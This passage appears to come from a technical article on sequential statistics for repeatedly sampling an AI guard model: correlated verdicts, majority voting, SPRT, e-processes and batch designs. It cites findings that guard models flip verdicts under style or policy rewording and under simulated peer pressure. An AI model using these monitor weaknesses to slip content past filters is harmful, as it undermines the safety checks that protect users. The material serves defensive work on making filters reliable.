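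On GSM8K the distinction made no practical difference, because the model nearly always repeated its answer. On AIME the test certified 24% of problems, compared with a nominal error rate of 5%, although the chosen answer appeared in less than half of the runs on average. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe caution that the 24% is not an estimated error rate. Each certificate concerns a single problem, and the test issued none for the 101 problems where the chosen answer failed to win a majority of the later runs. The certificates are not evidence about the model's average reliability.

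These are reasoning tasks, so the values of ρ don't carry over to guard models, but the two null hypotheses do. For a guard model, the realized null is that the model flags this particular text at most half the time, and the population null is that it flags a class of texts at most half the time on average. Neither hypothesis is about harm, so to infer harm from a flag probability, the operator must also know how flag probabilities are distributed among harmless and harmful texts.

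Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured ρ on a yes/no task closer to a guard model's. Seven open models each judged ten times per item, at temperature 0.7, whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. Among items with the same true label, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on the main benchmark, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Larger models' verdicts were not noticeably less correlated than those of small models.

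In their simulation, a single verdict was right about 86% of the time, and a majority vote of ten independent verdicts was right 99.6% of the time. When the verdicts were correlated at ρ = 0.5, the vote's accuracy was only 88.5%, and at ρ = 0.9 it was no better than one verdict.

### The running example with varying flag probabilities

The beta distribution is a standard way to describe probabilities that vary from case to case, and Zhang and Martinez use it for repeated verdicts. Suppose p(x) follows a Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution among harmless texts and a Beta(1.6, 0.4) distribution among harmful ones. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.8. For a Beta(a, b) distribution, ρ = 1/(a + b + 1), so ρ is 1/3 for both classes. Two thirds of harmless texts now have a flag probability below 0.064, but 5.2% have one above 0.5.

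The unchanged SPRT treats each new flag as independent evidence, but the chance of a flag on a harmless text rises from 10% to 40% after one flag and to 55% after two. Three straight flags therefore occur on 2.2% of harmless texts, compared with 0.1% if every harmless text had a constant flag probability of 10%. The SPRT also blocks texts that get three flags in four verdicts, which brings false blocks to 4.6% of harmless texts by the fourth verdict, against a target of 1%. Misses rise too, because 9.3% of harmful texts get two straight "safe" verdicts, which is enough for the SPRT to allow them.

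| Rule | False blocks, same p(x) | Misses, same p(x) | False blocks, varying p(x) | Misses, varying p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Seven-verdict vote | 0.27% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| SPRT | 0.43% | 4.4% | about 7% | about 14% |
| Majority of unlimited verdicts | 0% | 0% | 5.2% | 13.2% |

The last row shows the limit of majority voting. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) explains that repetition helps when the most common answer is right, but raises confidence in the error when the most common answer is wrong. In the example, adding runs makes a majority vote more likely to wrongly flag the 5.2% of harmless texts that the guard model usually flags.

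Even if unlimited runs gave the exact flag probability p(x) for each text, moving the cut-off away from one half would not solve the problem. To keep false blocks at 1%, the filter could block only texts with p(x) above about 0.78, so it would miss a third of harmful texts. No stopping rule can do better using this guard model's verdicts alone.

A filter can at least avoid overstating its evidence. The correct likelihood ratio averages over the possible flag probabilities in each class. After u flags and s "safe" verdicts, it is

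L = [B(1.6 + u, 0.4 + s) / B(1.6, 0.4)] / [B(0.2 + u, 1.8 + s) / B(0.2, 1.8)],

where B is the beta function. The first flag still multiplies L by 8, but a second straight flag multiplies it by only 2.2, a third by 1.6 and an eighth by 1.2. With the same thresholds as before, a block now takes eight straight flags instead of three, and allowing a text takes four straight "safe" verdicts instead of two. Mixed verdicts are far more expensive. One "safe" verdict raises the number of flags needed for a block from eight to 24, and one flag raises the number of "safe" verdicts needed to allow the text from four to 20.

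For many texts, even that many runs would not be enough. As verdicts accumulate, L approaches a fixed value,

2.16 · (p(x) / (1 − p(x)))^1.4.

This limit lies between the two thresholds whenever p(x) is between about 0.06 and 0.94. A text in that range may cross a threshold early by chance, but its evidence eventually settles between the two. About a third of harmless texts and 58% of harmful ones are in this range. The ordinary SPRT always reaches a decision eventually because it assumes only two flag probabilities are possible, and so it keeps adding evidence that the verdicts don't provide.

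### When to escalate

Given these numbers, a simple rule for the example could be to keep sampling while the verdicts agree, and to escalate the text to a different model or a person at the first disagreement. The filter allows a text after four straight "safe" verdicts and blocks it after eight straight flags.

| Text | Allowed | Blocked | Escalated | Average verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 76.6% | 0.5% | 22.9% | 3.7 |
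| Harmful | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 5.6 |

The filter meets both error targets on the texts it decides itself, though mistakes on escalated texts will add to the error rates. Escalation is frequent here because the example represents contested texts. A filter would escalate far fewer texts on ordinary traffic, where Na found that two runs of a reasoning guard disagreed on 2.5% of texts. The counts depend on the assumed beta distributions, which an operator has to estimate from labelled texts.

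Resampling is still worthwhile when verdicts on a text vary but texts in the same class have similar flag probabilities. If ρ were near 0, the original SPRT would be correct, and escalating at the first disagreement would waste reviewers' time. At the high values of ρ that Zhang and Martinez measured, even the second or third verdict adds little, and the money is better spent on a different source of evidence.

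Disagreement between runs can't reveal a text on which the guard model is consistently wrong. In the example, the rule allows 3.8% of harmful texts after four unanimous verdicts, and nothing in those verdicts marks them as mistakes. To catch such errors, an operator also needs to send some texts with unanimous verdicts for a second opinion, for instance a random sample.

### How common consistent mistakes are

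Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how many errors consistency checks miss. They asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers, then repeated each question in altered forms, such as paraphrased or with the options reordered. Inconsistent answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong. But most answers were consistent, and they included 60% of all wrong answers. For over three quarters of these consistent errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. Keeping only the consistent answers reduced the error rate by about a third.

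Finance questions have clearer answers than many safety decisions, so the 60% may not apply to guard models. However, *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that changes of style alone could flip some safety judges' verdicts, including those of a deployed guard model. The guard model's flips persisted when the test was repeated, so a majority vote would not have removed them. A second deployed guard model was unaffected.

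The wording of the safety policy in the prompt can have a similar effect. Weng and colleagues rewrote a policy without changing its meaning, and three human annotators confirmed that each rewrite was equivalent. They then measured how often verdicts flipped, minus the flip rate on identical reruns. The most disruptive rewrite moved the policy's exceptions into a section at the front, which flipped an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, 6.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Some of the flips occurred on clear cases. GPT-5.6-sol showed no extra flips, although it was one of the least consistent judges on identical reruns. A guard model can therefore be stable across reruns without being stable across wordings, or the reverse.

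*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating a fixed prompt measures sampling noise but not the effect of phrasing. The same limitation applies to a filter that always uses the same prompt, because every run shares whatever bias the phrasing introduces.

Lowering the temperature can hide this bias further. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.6-27B compared pairs of answers under 48 wordings of the same instructions. Cutting the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the chance that two runs with the same prompt disagreed from 35% to 0.6%, but increased the variation between wordings nearly fivefold. This can happen because a low temperature turns even a slight preference into a fixed answer. If "unsafe" is slightly more likely under one wording and "safe" is slightly more likely under another,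 the model answers "unsafe" every time under the first and "safe" every time under the second.

### Whether different models or prompts help

An operator can instead draw the extra verdicts from different models or prompts, whose mistakes may not coincide. Some evidence supports this. In the policy test by Weng and colleagues, for every pair of models, less than a fifth of the texts that flipped for either model flipped for both. Averaging over models should therefore remove much of the error that comes from policy wording, but it removes much less of the error that comes from misreading the text.

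Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models classified each pair by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Kohli applied the effective-sample-size formula to the correlation between the models' errors and found that the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single model's was 71.8%.

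Part of this correlation arises because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree. But on the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

Kohli also tried the obvious ways of making the panel more diverse:

| Panel | Independent votes |
|---|---|
| Nine models, original prompt | 2.18 |
| Reworded prompt | 2.17 |
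| Labels in reverse order | 2.15 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.17 |
| Written reasoning before the answer | 1.94 |
| Best model from each of the seven families | 1.93 |

Rewording the prompts and raising the temperature barely changed how alike the models' errors were, and written reasoning made them more alike. These tests changed the prompt for all nine models at once, so they don't measure the benefit of giving each model a different prompt. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all between models from different companies.

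Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, come closer to that test and to the guard model's task. They asked ten judges, made from five open models with two prompt styles each, which of two answers was better. The ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones on a general benchmark and 2.89 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of answer pairs labelled for safety. On the general benchmark, judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style. Adding a second copy of a judge, trained from a different random seed, raised the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11.

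More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different providers, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 on the general benchmark and 0.60 on the safety pairs. On the safety pairs, the three models were equivalent to 1.37 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, slightly below the average for the individual models.

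Mixing strong and weak models worked better. The errors of frontier and open models had an average correlation of only 0.07 on the general benchmark. A panel of six frontier and five open models was worth 3.83 independent judges on that benchmark and 3.11 on the safety pairs. Its majority vote was right on 71.3% of the safety pairs, the best result of any panel Hossain and colleagues tested. On the general benchmark, however, the three strong models alone were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number of judges measures independence and doesn't predict accuracy.

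Confident mistakes may be the hardest for a second model to catch. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) selected the most confident errors of a separate scoring model and gave the same cases to language-model judges. On seven sets of graded ratings, the judges repeated the wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from how often they generally give that answer. The task was scoring against a rubric, not filtering, but if guard models showed the same pattern, a second model would often confirm the mistake and so be a weaker check on unanimous verdicts.

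Adding a different model is therefore more useful than rerunning the first, but an operator can't count its vote as independent evidence. An operator can test how much the second model adds by running both on labelled texts and counting how often the second is right where the first is wrong. The choice of which model to query next also depends on price. A human reviewer may add more than another model. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kind of task, about twice as many as the nine models.

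### Hiding earlier verdicts from later reviewers

A second reviewer adds less if it can see what the first one decided. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open models label texts from six safety datasets as safe or unsafe. Each model judged a text alone, then judged it again after reading a message with opinions from six peers. These opinions were simulated, not taken from the panel's actual votes. In a control condition, the six peers abstained.

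| Condition | False alarms, average model | False alarms, majority of six |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers give the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% |

The models shared some mistakes even when each judged alone. Their majority vote raised false alarms on 21.6% of harmless texts, compared with the 8.6% expected if their errors had been independent. After the misleading message, the panel flagged every harmless text in all six datasets. Voting could not correct this error because the message had already moved most of the models toward flagging.

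The models adopted a contrary "unsafe" label 75% of the time but a contrary "safe" label only 17%, so the panel's miss rate rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. Even one wrong peer raised the share of harmless texts that models switched to "unsafe" by about 12 percentage points.

Susceptibility varied between models. Among four OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its verdict on every harmless text it had first judged correctly, while GPT-4.1 mini did so on 8–20%, depending on the dataset. Telling a model to think independently did not reliably fix the problem. In the one model on which Hu and Qu could measure recovery well, the instruction reversed only 44% of the changed verdicts.

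An operator can avoid this problem by sending an escalated text to the next model without the earlier verdicts, the number of flags or the first model's reasoning, and combining the verdicts afterwards. Repeated runs of one guard model need the same precaution. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe note that runs which continue from the same sampled reasoning are correlated even on a single text, so each run should start from only the text and the policy.

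## Checking after every verdict without inflating the error rate

Even if every run is independent and starts afresh, the rule for when to stop sampling can raise the filter's error rate. Ordinary significance tests do not account for optional stopping, which means looking at the data so far and then deciding whether to collect more. A test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time if the analyst applies it once, but each further look adds another chance of a false rejection. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that testing normally distributed data at the 5% level after every observation produces a false positive about 14% of the time with five looks and 19% with ten.

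The error rate keeps climbing with more looks at the data. Bibaut, Kallus and Lindon (2022) point out in *Near-Optimal, Near-Calibrated, Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences* that an ordinary test will eventually reject a true hypothesis at any chosen level, so an analyst who wants to disprove something only has to keep sampling. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to doing this, as cited by Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*.

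Repeated testing also inflates the error rate for a guard model. Suppose the model flags a text exactly half the time, and after each verdict the operator applies an exact 5% test of the hypothesis that it flags the text at most half the time. The test rejects this true hypothesis after five flags in five verdicts, seven in eight, nine in eleven, and so on. It does so at least once in 5.1% of runs within ten verdicts and in 9.9% within 20. The error rate rises more slowly than in the 1969 figures because, with so few verdicts, each single test has a false-positive rate well below 5%.

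### What the SPRT's guarantee covers

The SPRT also checks after every verdict, but Wald's argument for its thresholds covers every sequence that ends in a block, however long. The error guarantee applies to the complete rule and may not hold if an operator departs from it.

If an operator blocked a text as soon as its score was positive, the filter in the running example would block 19% of harmless texts within two verdicts, because a flag makes the score positive whether it comes first or follows a single "safe" verdict. Moving the cap midway also inflates the error rate. The earlier error rates for capped tests assume a cap fixed in advance, so they don't apply if the operator ends the test whenever the score favours a block.

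Extending a finished test can also add errors. If the operator draws an eighth verdict whenever the seven-verdict vote ends with three flags, and blocks if the eighth is also a flag, false blocks rise from 0.27% to 0.50%.

The filter can keep sampling after the score reaches the lower threshold while barely increasing false blocks, provided it blocks only if the likelihood ratio later reaches 100. Even if it sampled forever, false blocks would rise only from 0.43% to 0.44%. Requiring a likelihood ratio of at least 100 for every block limits false blocks under any stopping rule.

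### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. It is never negative, and if the null hypothesis is true, its average value at the moment of stopping is at most 1 under any stopping rule that depends only on the verdicts seen so far.

Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, states that if the null hypothesis is true, an e-process ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The proof takes a few lines:

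1. Choose any number of verdicts N, and stop when the e-process first reaches 1/α or after N verdicts, whichever comes first.
2. This is a stopping rule, so the average value of the e-process at that moment is at most 1.
3. In every run that reached 1/α, the value is at least 1/α. In the other runs it is at least zero. The average is therefore at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α within N verdicts.
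4. That probability is therefore at most α. Since this holds for every N, it also holds with no limit on the number of verdicts.

The likelihood ratio is an e-process. If the text is harmless, the next verdict multiplies it by p₁/p₀ with probability p₀ and by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) with probability 1 − p₀. The average factor is

p₀ · p₁/p₀ + (1 − p₀) · (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = p₁ + (1 − p₁) = 1.

In the running example, this average is 0.1 · 8 + 0.9 · 2/9 = 1. Another verdict leaves the average ratio unchanged, so choosing when to draw one cannot raise it. A filter that blocks only when the ratio reaches 100 therefore blocks at most 1% of harmless texts, even if the operator pauses the test, extends it or changes the cap after seeing some verdicts.

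The actual rate in the example, 0.44%, is less than half of that limit. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, give an exact account of the unused part. For a threshold b and a maximum of N verdicts,

1 = b · P(crossing) + overshoot + decrease + remainder.

The overshoot is the average excess above b at the crossing, counting runs that never cross as zero. The decrease is any average loss before crossing, and the remainder is the average value left in runs that have not crossed. The likelihood ratio has no decrease, and without a cap the remainder in this example shrinks to zero, so the whole gap is overshoot. When the filter blocks a harmless text, the ratio averages about 225 instead of 100.

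### When the guard model's flag rates are unknown

The limit on false blocks can hold even if the operator doesn't know the two flag probabilities exactly. In the running example, each verdict on a text with flag probability p multiplies the likelihood ratio by 8p + (2/9)(1 − p) on average, which is at most 1 for every p up to 0.1. The limit therefore covers every harmless text that the guard model flags at most 10% of the time. It fails for a harmless text with p = 0.3, where the average factor is about 2.6. Since flag probabilities vary between texts, many guard models will flag some harmless texts this often.

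If the operator can't name a suitable upper limit on p(x) for harmless texts, the filter can test the hypothesis that p(x) is at most 1/2. This is the realized null described earlier, which concerns the value of p(x) rather than whether the text is harmful.

Ramdas and colleagues explain such tests through betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each verdict, stakes a fraction λ of it on "unsafe" at even odds. A flag multiplies the money by 1 + λ, and a "safe" verdict multiplies it by 1 − λ. After u flags and s "safe" verdicts, the gambler has

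(1 + λ)^u · (1 − λ)^s.

Each verdict multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(2p − 1) on average. If p is at most 1/2, this factor is at most 1, so the gambler's money is an e-process. The operator can reject the hypothesis that p is at most 1/2 at the 5% level once the money reaches 20.

The best stake depends on the unknown flag probability. For p = 0.8, the money grows fastest in the long run with λ = 2p − 1 = 0.6, which gives the likelihood ratio of 0.8 against 0.5. The logarithm of this ratio rises by 0.193 per verdict on average, so reaching 20 takes about 15.5 verdicts, plus some overshoot. For the likelihood ratio of 0.8 against 0.1, the logarithm rises seven times as fast, because flag rates of 80% and 10% are much easier to tell apart than 80% and 50%.

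To avoid guessing p, the gambler can divide the starting unit among many strategies, each suited to a different flag probability, and add up their winnings. This is called the method of mixtures. Spreading the money evenly over flag probabilities q from 1/2 to 1 gives

E = 2^(n+1) · ∫ q^u · (1 − q)^s dq, for q from 1/2 to 1,

where n = u + s. Each strategy's money averages no more than its initial share if the hypothesis is true, so the total is also an e-process.

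After n straight flags, the integral reduces to E = (2^(n+1) − 1)/(n + 1), which is 18.1 after six and 31.9 after seven. The mixture therefore needs seven straight flags to reach the 5% level. A gambler who stakes everything each time has 32 units after five flags, but a single "safe" verdict permanently reduces the money to zero.

The table compares these two tests with a fixed-sample-size test and a more general rule. Each entry is the number of verdicts needed if the rest are flags.

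| "Safe" verdicts | Ordinary test, one look | Everything staked | Uniform mixture | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 53 |
| 1 | 8 | never | 11 | 57 |
| 2 | 11 | never | 14 | 62 |

The general rule comes from *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*. It certifies that the most frequent answer so far is the model's most common answer, however many different answers are possible. After k samples it stops if the leader's share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 3η, where

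η = √(ln(2k(k + 1)/δ) / (2k))

and δ is the permitted error rate. The rule needs the factor of three because the rival's true share may differ from its observed share by up to 2η and the true leader's by up to η. To allow for checking after every sample, it assigns an error allowance of δ/(k(k + 1)) to sample k, and these allowances add up to δ. Without this correction, 17 unanimous answers would be enough.

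The paper's experiments drew at most 20 answers per question, too few for the certified rule to stop early even when every answer agreed. They instead used an uncertified rule, which can stop as early as the ninth sample because it doesn't correct for repeated checks or for more than two possible answers. A filter with only two possible verdicts doesn't need the general rule and can use the mixture.

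### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an operator, after every verdict, a range of flag probabilities that fits the verdicts so far. With probability at least 95%, every range in a 95% confidence sequence contains the true p(x), so the operator can stop whenever the range is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval guarantees this coverage only at a single sample size fixed in advance.

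Bibaut and colleagues describe the standard construction, which is to test every candidate value and keep those that the test has not rejected. For a guard model, the operator can compare each candidate q with a uniform mixture over all flag probabilities from 0 to 1, and keep q if

∫ r^u · (1 − r)^s dr, for r from 0 to 1, is less than 20 · q^u · (1 − q)^s.

After eight flags in ten verdicts, the confidence sequence runs from 0.35 to 0.99, while the ordinary exact interval runs from 0.44 to 0.97. After 32 flags in 40 verdicts, the confidence sequence has narrowed to 0.57 to 0.94.

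This is useful when the cut-off is not one half. In the earlier example with varying flag probabilities, the cut-off needed to keep false blocks at 1% was about 0.78. Placing the whole 95% range above 0.78 takes 26 flags in a row, which is too many for most live filters.

### Certifying a model's most common answer

Researchers have used these methods mainly to decide when to stop sampling a language model's answers to a question. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) proposes the Martingale Majority Certificate, which stops sampling when it can certify that the leading answer is the one the model gives most often. It assumes that the runs are independent given the prompt and that one answer is more common than every other.

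The certificate uses two e-processes. The first tests the leader against the runner-up, and the second tests the leader against all the remaining answers combined. Before each draw, the method identifies the leader and runner-up from the earlier draws, so a new answer can't influence the bet on itself. Sampling stops when both e-processes have reached 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error rate. If the budget runs out first, the method returns the majority answer and marks it as uncertified.

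With only two possible verdicts, the first e-process is the one that matters. One of the recommended settings is the uniform mixture from 1/2 to 1, except that it bets on whichever verdict is ahead instead of always on "unsafe". Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate the number of samples as roughly

2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² · ln(1/ε),

where p₁ and p₂ are here the probabilities of the two most common answers. With a permitted error rate of 5%, this gives about 17 verdicts for a text that the guard model flags 80% of the time, and about 150 for one that it flags 60% of the time.

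They tested the method on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a permitted error rate of 10%, the results were:

| Budget | Average samples used | Accuracy, full budget | Accuracy, certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| 50 | 39.3 | 62.2% | 61.8% |
| 100 | 74.9 | 62.2% | 62.2% |

The method saved a quarter of the samples at the largest budget but only 3% at the smallest. Raising the permitted error rate to 40% made little difference, and the method still used an average of 73.1 samples out of 100. This suggests that most of the samples went to questions where the answers were too divided to certify at either error rate. The method also certifies only which answer the model gives most often, and that answer was wrong on nearly two fifths of the problems.

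Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, address questions with many possible answers. Their method tests whether one answer, chosen before sampling starts, is more common than every other single answer. It also assumes independent runs, but it doesn't need a list of the possible answers. It divides the permitted error rate equally among three parts:

- An e-process compares the chosen answer with its closest rival so far.
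- A confidence sequence gives a lower limit for the chosen answer's probability.
- A separate calculation gives an upper limit for the probability of any answer that has not appeared yet.

CITE certifies an answer when the e-process reaches 3/ε and the answer's lower limit is above the upper limit for unseen answers. Comparing the two limits guards against the possibility that a more common answer has, by chance, not yet appeared.

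CITE needed far fewer samples when the answers were more concentrated. On ER-REASON, a benchmark of emergency-room decisions, it certified at least 98% of Qwen3-30B's chosen answers after about 12 samples on average. In a simulation meant to resemble a language model's more scattered answers, it certified 93% within 512 samples, after 234 on average. The Martingale Majority Certificate certified at most 0.2% in that simulation, even with 2,048 samples, because it requires the leading answer to be more common than all the answers below second place combined.

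To check the error rate, Ota and colleagues also tested whether the methods would certify the second most common answer. The highest false certification rate across all methods, problems and budgets was 5.2%, against a nominal 5%, and they attribute the excess to simulation noise.

CITE has no advantage for a guard model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe". No unseen third verdict is possible, so the operator can use a single e-process with a threshold of 1/ε instead of 3/ε. CITE would be more useful if the guard model also named one of many types of harm.

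*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can decline to answer, with a certified mode that has proven error limits and a practical mode that doesn't. The certified mode had the same budget problem as the 53-sample rule, because it could never stop early with only 16 samples available per question. The language-model experiments therefore used the practical mode. On GSM8K, it used 22.3% fewer samples than always taking eight, but it declined to answer 18.8% of the questions.

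### The price of stopping at any time

A test that stays valid under every stopping rule loses power because it guards against rules the operator will never use. de la Peña and colleagues show that the operator can recover some of that power by committing to a maximum number of verdicts. The operator can then lower the threshold until the probability of a false rejection within that maximum is just below the target. Stopping earlier keeps the error rate below the target, but continuing past the maximum may push it above.

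The next table shows this for the hypothesis that the guard model flags a text at most half the time, with up to 20 verdicts. Under this hypothesis, a false rejection is most likely when p(x) is exactly 1/2.

| Rule | False rejections | Rejections at p(x) = 0.8 | Average verdicts at p(x) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test after every verdict | 9.9% | 90% | 10.2 |
| Ordinary 5% test once, after 20 | 2.1% | 80% | 20 |
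| Mixture, threshold 11 | 3.7% | 74% | 12.9 |
| Mixture, threshold 20 | 1.8% | 69% | 14.8 |

Setting a limit of 20 verdicts in advance lets the operator lower the mixture's threshold from 20 to 11. The detection rate for texts with a flag probability of 0.8 rises by five percentage points, and the test needs about two fewer verdicts on average. The ordinary single-look test detects still more but always uses all 20 verdicts. Testing after every verdict at the ordinary 5% level looks best in the last two columns only because it exceeds the error limit.

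The mixture with a threshold of 20 is therefore worth using mainly when the operator can't commit to a maximum number of verdicts, for example because the available time depends on server load. An operator who knows the schedule can do better with a group-sequential design, which plans the looks in advance.

### A separate e-process for misses

Limiting false blocks does not limit misses. A filter that never blocks anything has no false blocks at all. In the running example, suppose the filter blocks when the likelihood ratio reaches 100 and allows every text that has not reached it by the cap. False blocks stay below 0.5% at any cap, but misses depend on the cap:

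| Cap | Misses |
|---|---|
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 4.1% |

A cap of eight verdicts meets both targets, but almost every harmless text then takes all eight because the filter has no rule for allowing a text early.

The filter can limit both false blocks and misses by running two e-processes on the same verdicts. The first measures evidence against the text being harmless, and the second measures evidence against it being harmful. The filter blocks the text if the first reaches 1/α and allows it if the second reaches 1/β, whichever happens first. By Ville's inequality, the probability of blocking a harmless text is at most α, and the probability of allowing a harmful one is at most β.

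If the flag probabilities are known, the first e-process is the likelihood ratio L and the second is 1/L. With thresholds of 100 and 20, the test is the SPRT with the guaranteed thresholds given earlier. The second e-process is also valid for every harmful text that the guard model flags at least 80% of the time.

If the flag probabilities are unknown, the first e-process can be the mixture test of the hypothesis that p(x) is at most 1/2. The second can be its mirror image, which bets on "safe" to test the hypothesis that p(x) is at least 1/2. Blocking a text then takes nine straight flags instead of the SPRT's three, and allowing one takes seven straight "safe" verdicts instead of two. A false block now means blocking a text that the guard model flags at most half the time, and a miss means allowing one that it flags at least half the time, so neither error rate counts mistakes that the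 guard model makes on most runs.

When a text's flag probability is near one half, neither e-process is likely to reach its threshold soon. The operator can stop at any point and escalate the text without exceeding either error limit on the filter's own decisions. If the filter must decide by itself when time runs out, allowing the text keeps false blocks within their limit but can push misses above β, and blocking it does the reverse.

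## Group-sequential designs: sampling in parallel batches

The SPRT and the e-processes described so far draw one verdict at a time, so each extra verdict makes the user wait for another run of the guard model. An operator can avoid most of this delay by starting several runs at once, since a batch of four takes little longer than a single run. A group-sequential design draws verdicts in batches and may stop only between batches.

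A batch is complete only when its slowest run finishes. If one run in 20 is unusually slow, a batch of three contains at least one slow run 14% of the time, and a batch of seven does 30% of the time. Running seven in parallel is still much faster than running them one after another.

Bartroff (2007), in *Asymptotically optimal multistage tests of simple hypotheses*, writes the average sampling cost as

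c · E(N) + d · E(M),

where N is the number of observations, M is the number of batches, c is the cost of an observation and d is the cost of a batch. For a guard model, c is the price of one verdict and d is the cost of making the user wait for one round. Many small batches save verdicts but add waiting, and a few large batches do the opposite.

### The running example in two batches

Suppose the filter first draws three verdicts at once. It allows the text if none is a flag and blocks it if all three are. Otherwise it draws four more at once and blocks the text if at least four of the seven verdicts are flags.

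On the harmless text, the first three verdicts contain no flags 72.9% of the time and three flags 0.1% of the time. The test stops in either case, so 27% of tests need a second round. The average test uses 3 + 0.27 · 4 = 4.1 verdicts and 1.27 rounds. On the harmful text, 48% of tests need a second round.

| Rule | False blocks | Misses | Verdicts, harmless | Verdicts, harmful | Rounds, harmless | Rounds, harmful |
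|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at once | 0.27% | 3.3% | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Three, then four if needed | 0.33% | 3.6% | 4.1 | 4.9 | 1.27 | 1.48 |
| SPRT, one at a time | 0.43% | 4.4% | 2.7 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The two-batch design takes 53% fewer rounds than the SPRT on the harmless text and 62% fewer on the harmful one, but uses 49% and 27% more verdicts, respectively. Under Bartroff's formula, it is better than the SPRT on the harmless text if a round of waiting counts as more than about 0.9 of a verdict. It also limits the number of rounds in the worst case, a text with a flag probability of one half. Such a text takes 1.75 rounds on average and never more than two, while the SPRT can average almost six.

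The design allows a text if the first three verdicts are all "safe" and blocks it if all three are flags, so its decision differs from that of the seven-verdict vote only when the next four verdicts would all have gone the other way. Together, these cases add 0.06 percentage points to false blocks and 0.25 to misses.

### Curtailment and futility

The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* distinguishes stopping a test early for curtailment, when a significant final result has become impossible, from stopping it for futility, when such a result has become very unlikely.

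Curtailment alone can't end the seven-verdict vote after three verdicts, because a majority takes four. The operator could instead draw four verdicts and then three, stopping after the first batch if all four agree. This gives the same decisions as the full vote, but averages 5.0 verdicts and 1.34 rounds on the harmless text, and 5.8 verdicts and 1.59 rounds on the harmful text. The three-then-four design has lower averages on all four measures because it can stop slightly before the result is certain. Law, Grayling and Mander (2020) call this stochastic curtailment in *A stochastically curtailed two-arm randomised phase II trial design for binary outcomes*.

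Curtailment is also useful within a batch. Reasoning chains differ in length, so some verdicts arrive before others. The filter can act and cancel the unfinished runs as soon as the missing verdicts can no longer change its decision. But it should not treat the first few arrivals as a complete batch. If the guard model takes longer to explain a flag than a "safe" verdict, the early arrivals will contain too few flags.

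A clinical trial stops for futility when the treatment is unlikely to prove effective, much as a filter can stop early and allow a text that is unlikely to collect enough flags. *Optimal futility stopping boundaries for binary endpoints* describes a two-stage trial that ends after n₁ patients if at most r₁ of them respond to the treatment. The filter's rule for allowing a text has the same form, with n₁ = 3 and r₁ = 0. Most traffic is harmless, and nearly every harmless text would take all seven verdicts without this rule, so it saves far more verdicts than the rule for blocking early.

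The manual for Stata's *gsbounds*, a command that calculates stopping boundaries, distinguishes binding from non-binding futility rules. If a rule is binding, continuing after the test has crossed the futility boundary can push false rejections above their limit. A non-binding rule keeps them within the limit whether or not sampling continues, but it needs a larger maximum sample. In one of Stata's five-look examples, the maximum sample is larger than a fixed test's by 25% with a non-binding rule and by 20% with a binding one. The difference is negligible in the running example, where false blocks would rise only from 0.33% to 0.34% if the operator ignored the rule and always drew four more verdicts after three "safe" ones.

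### Boundaries from clinical trials

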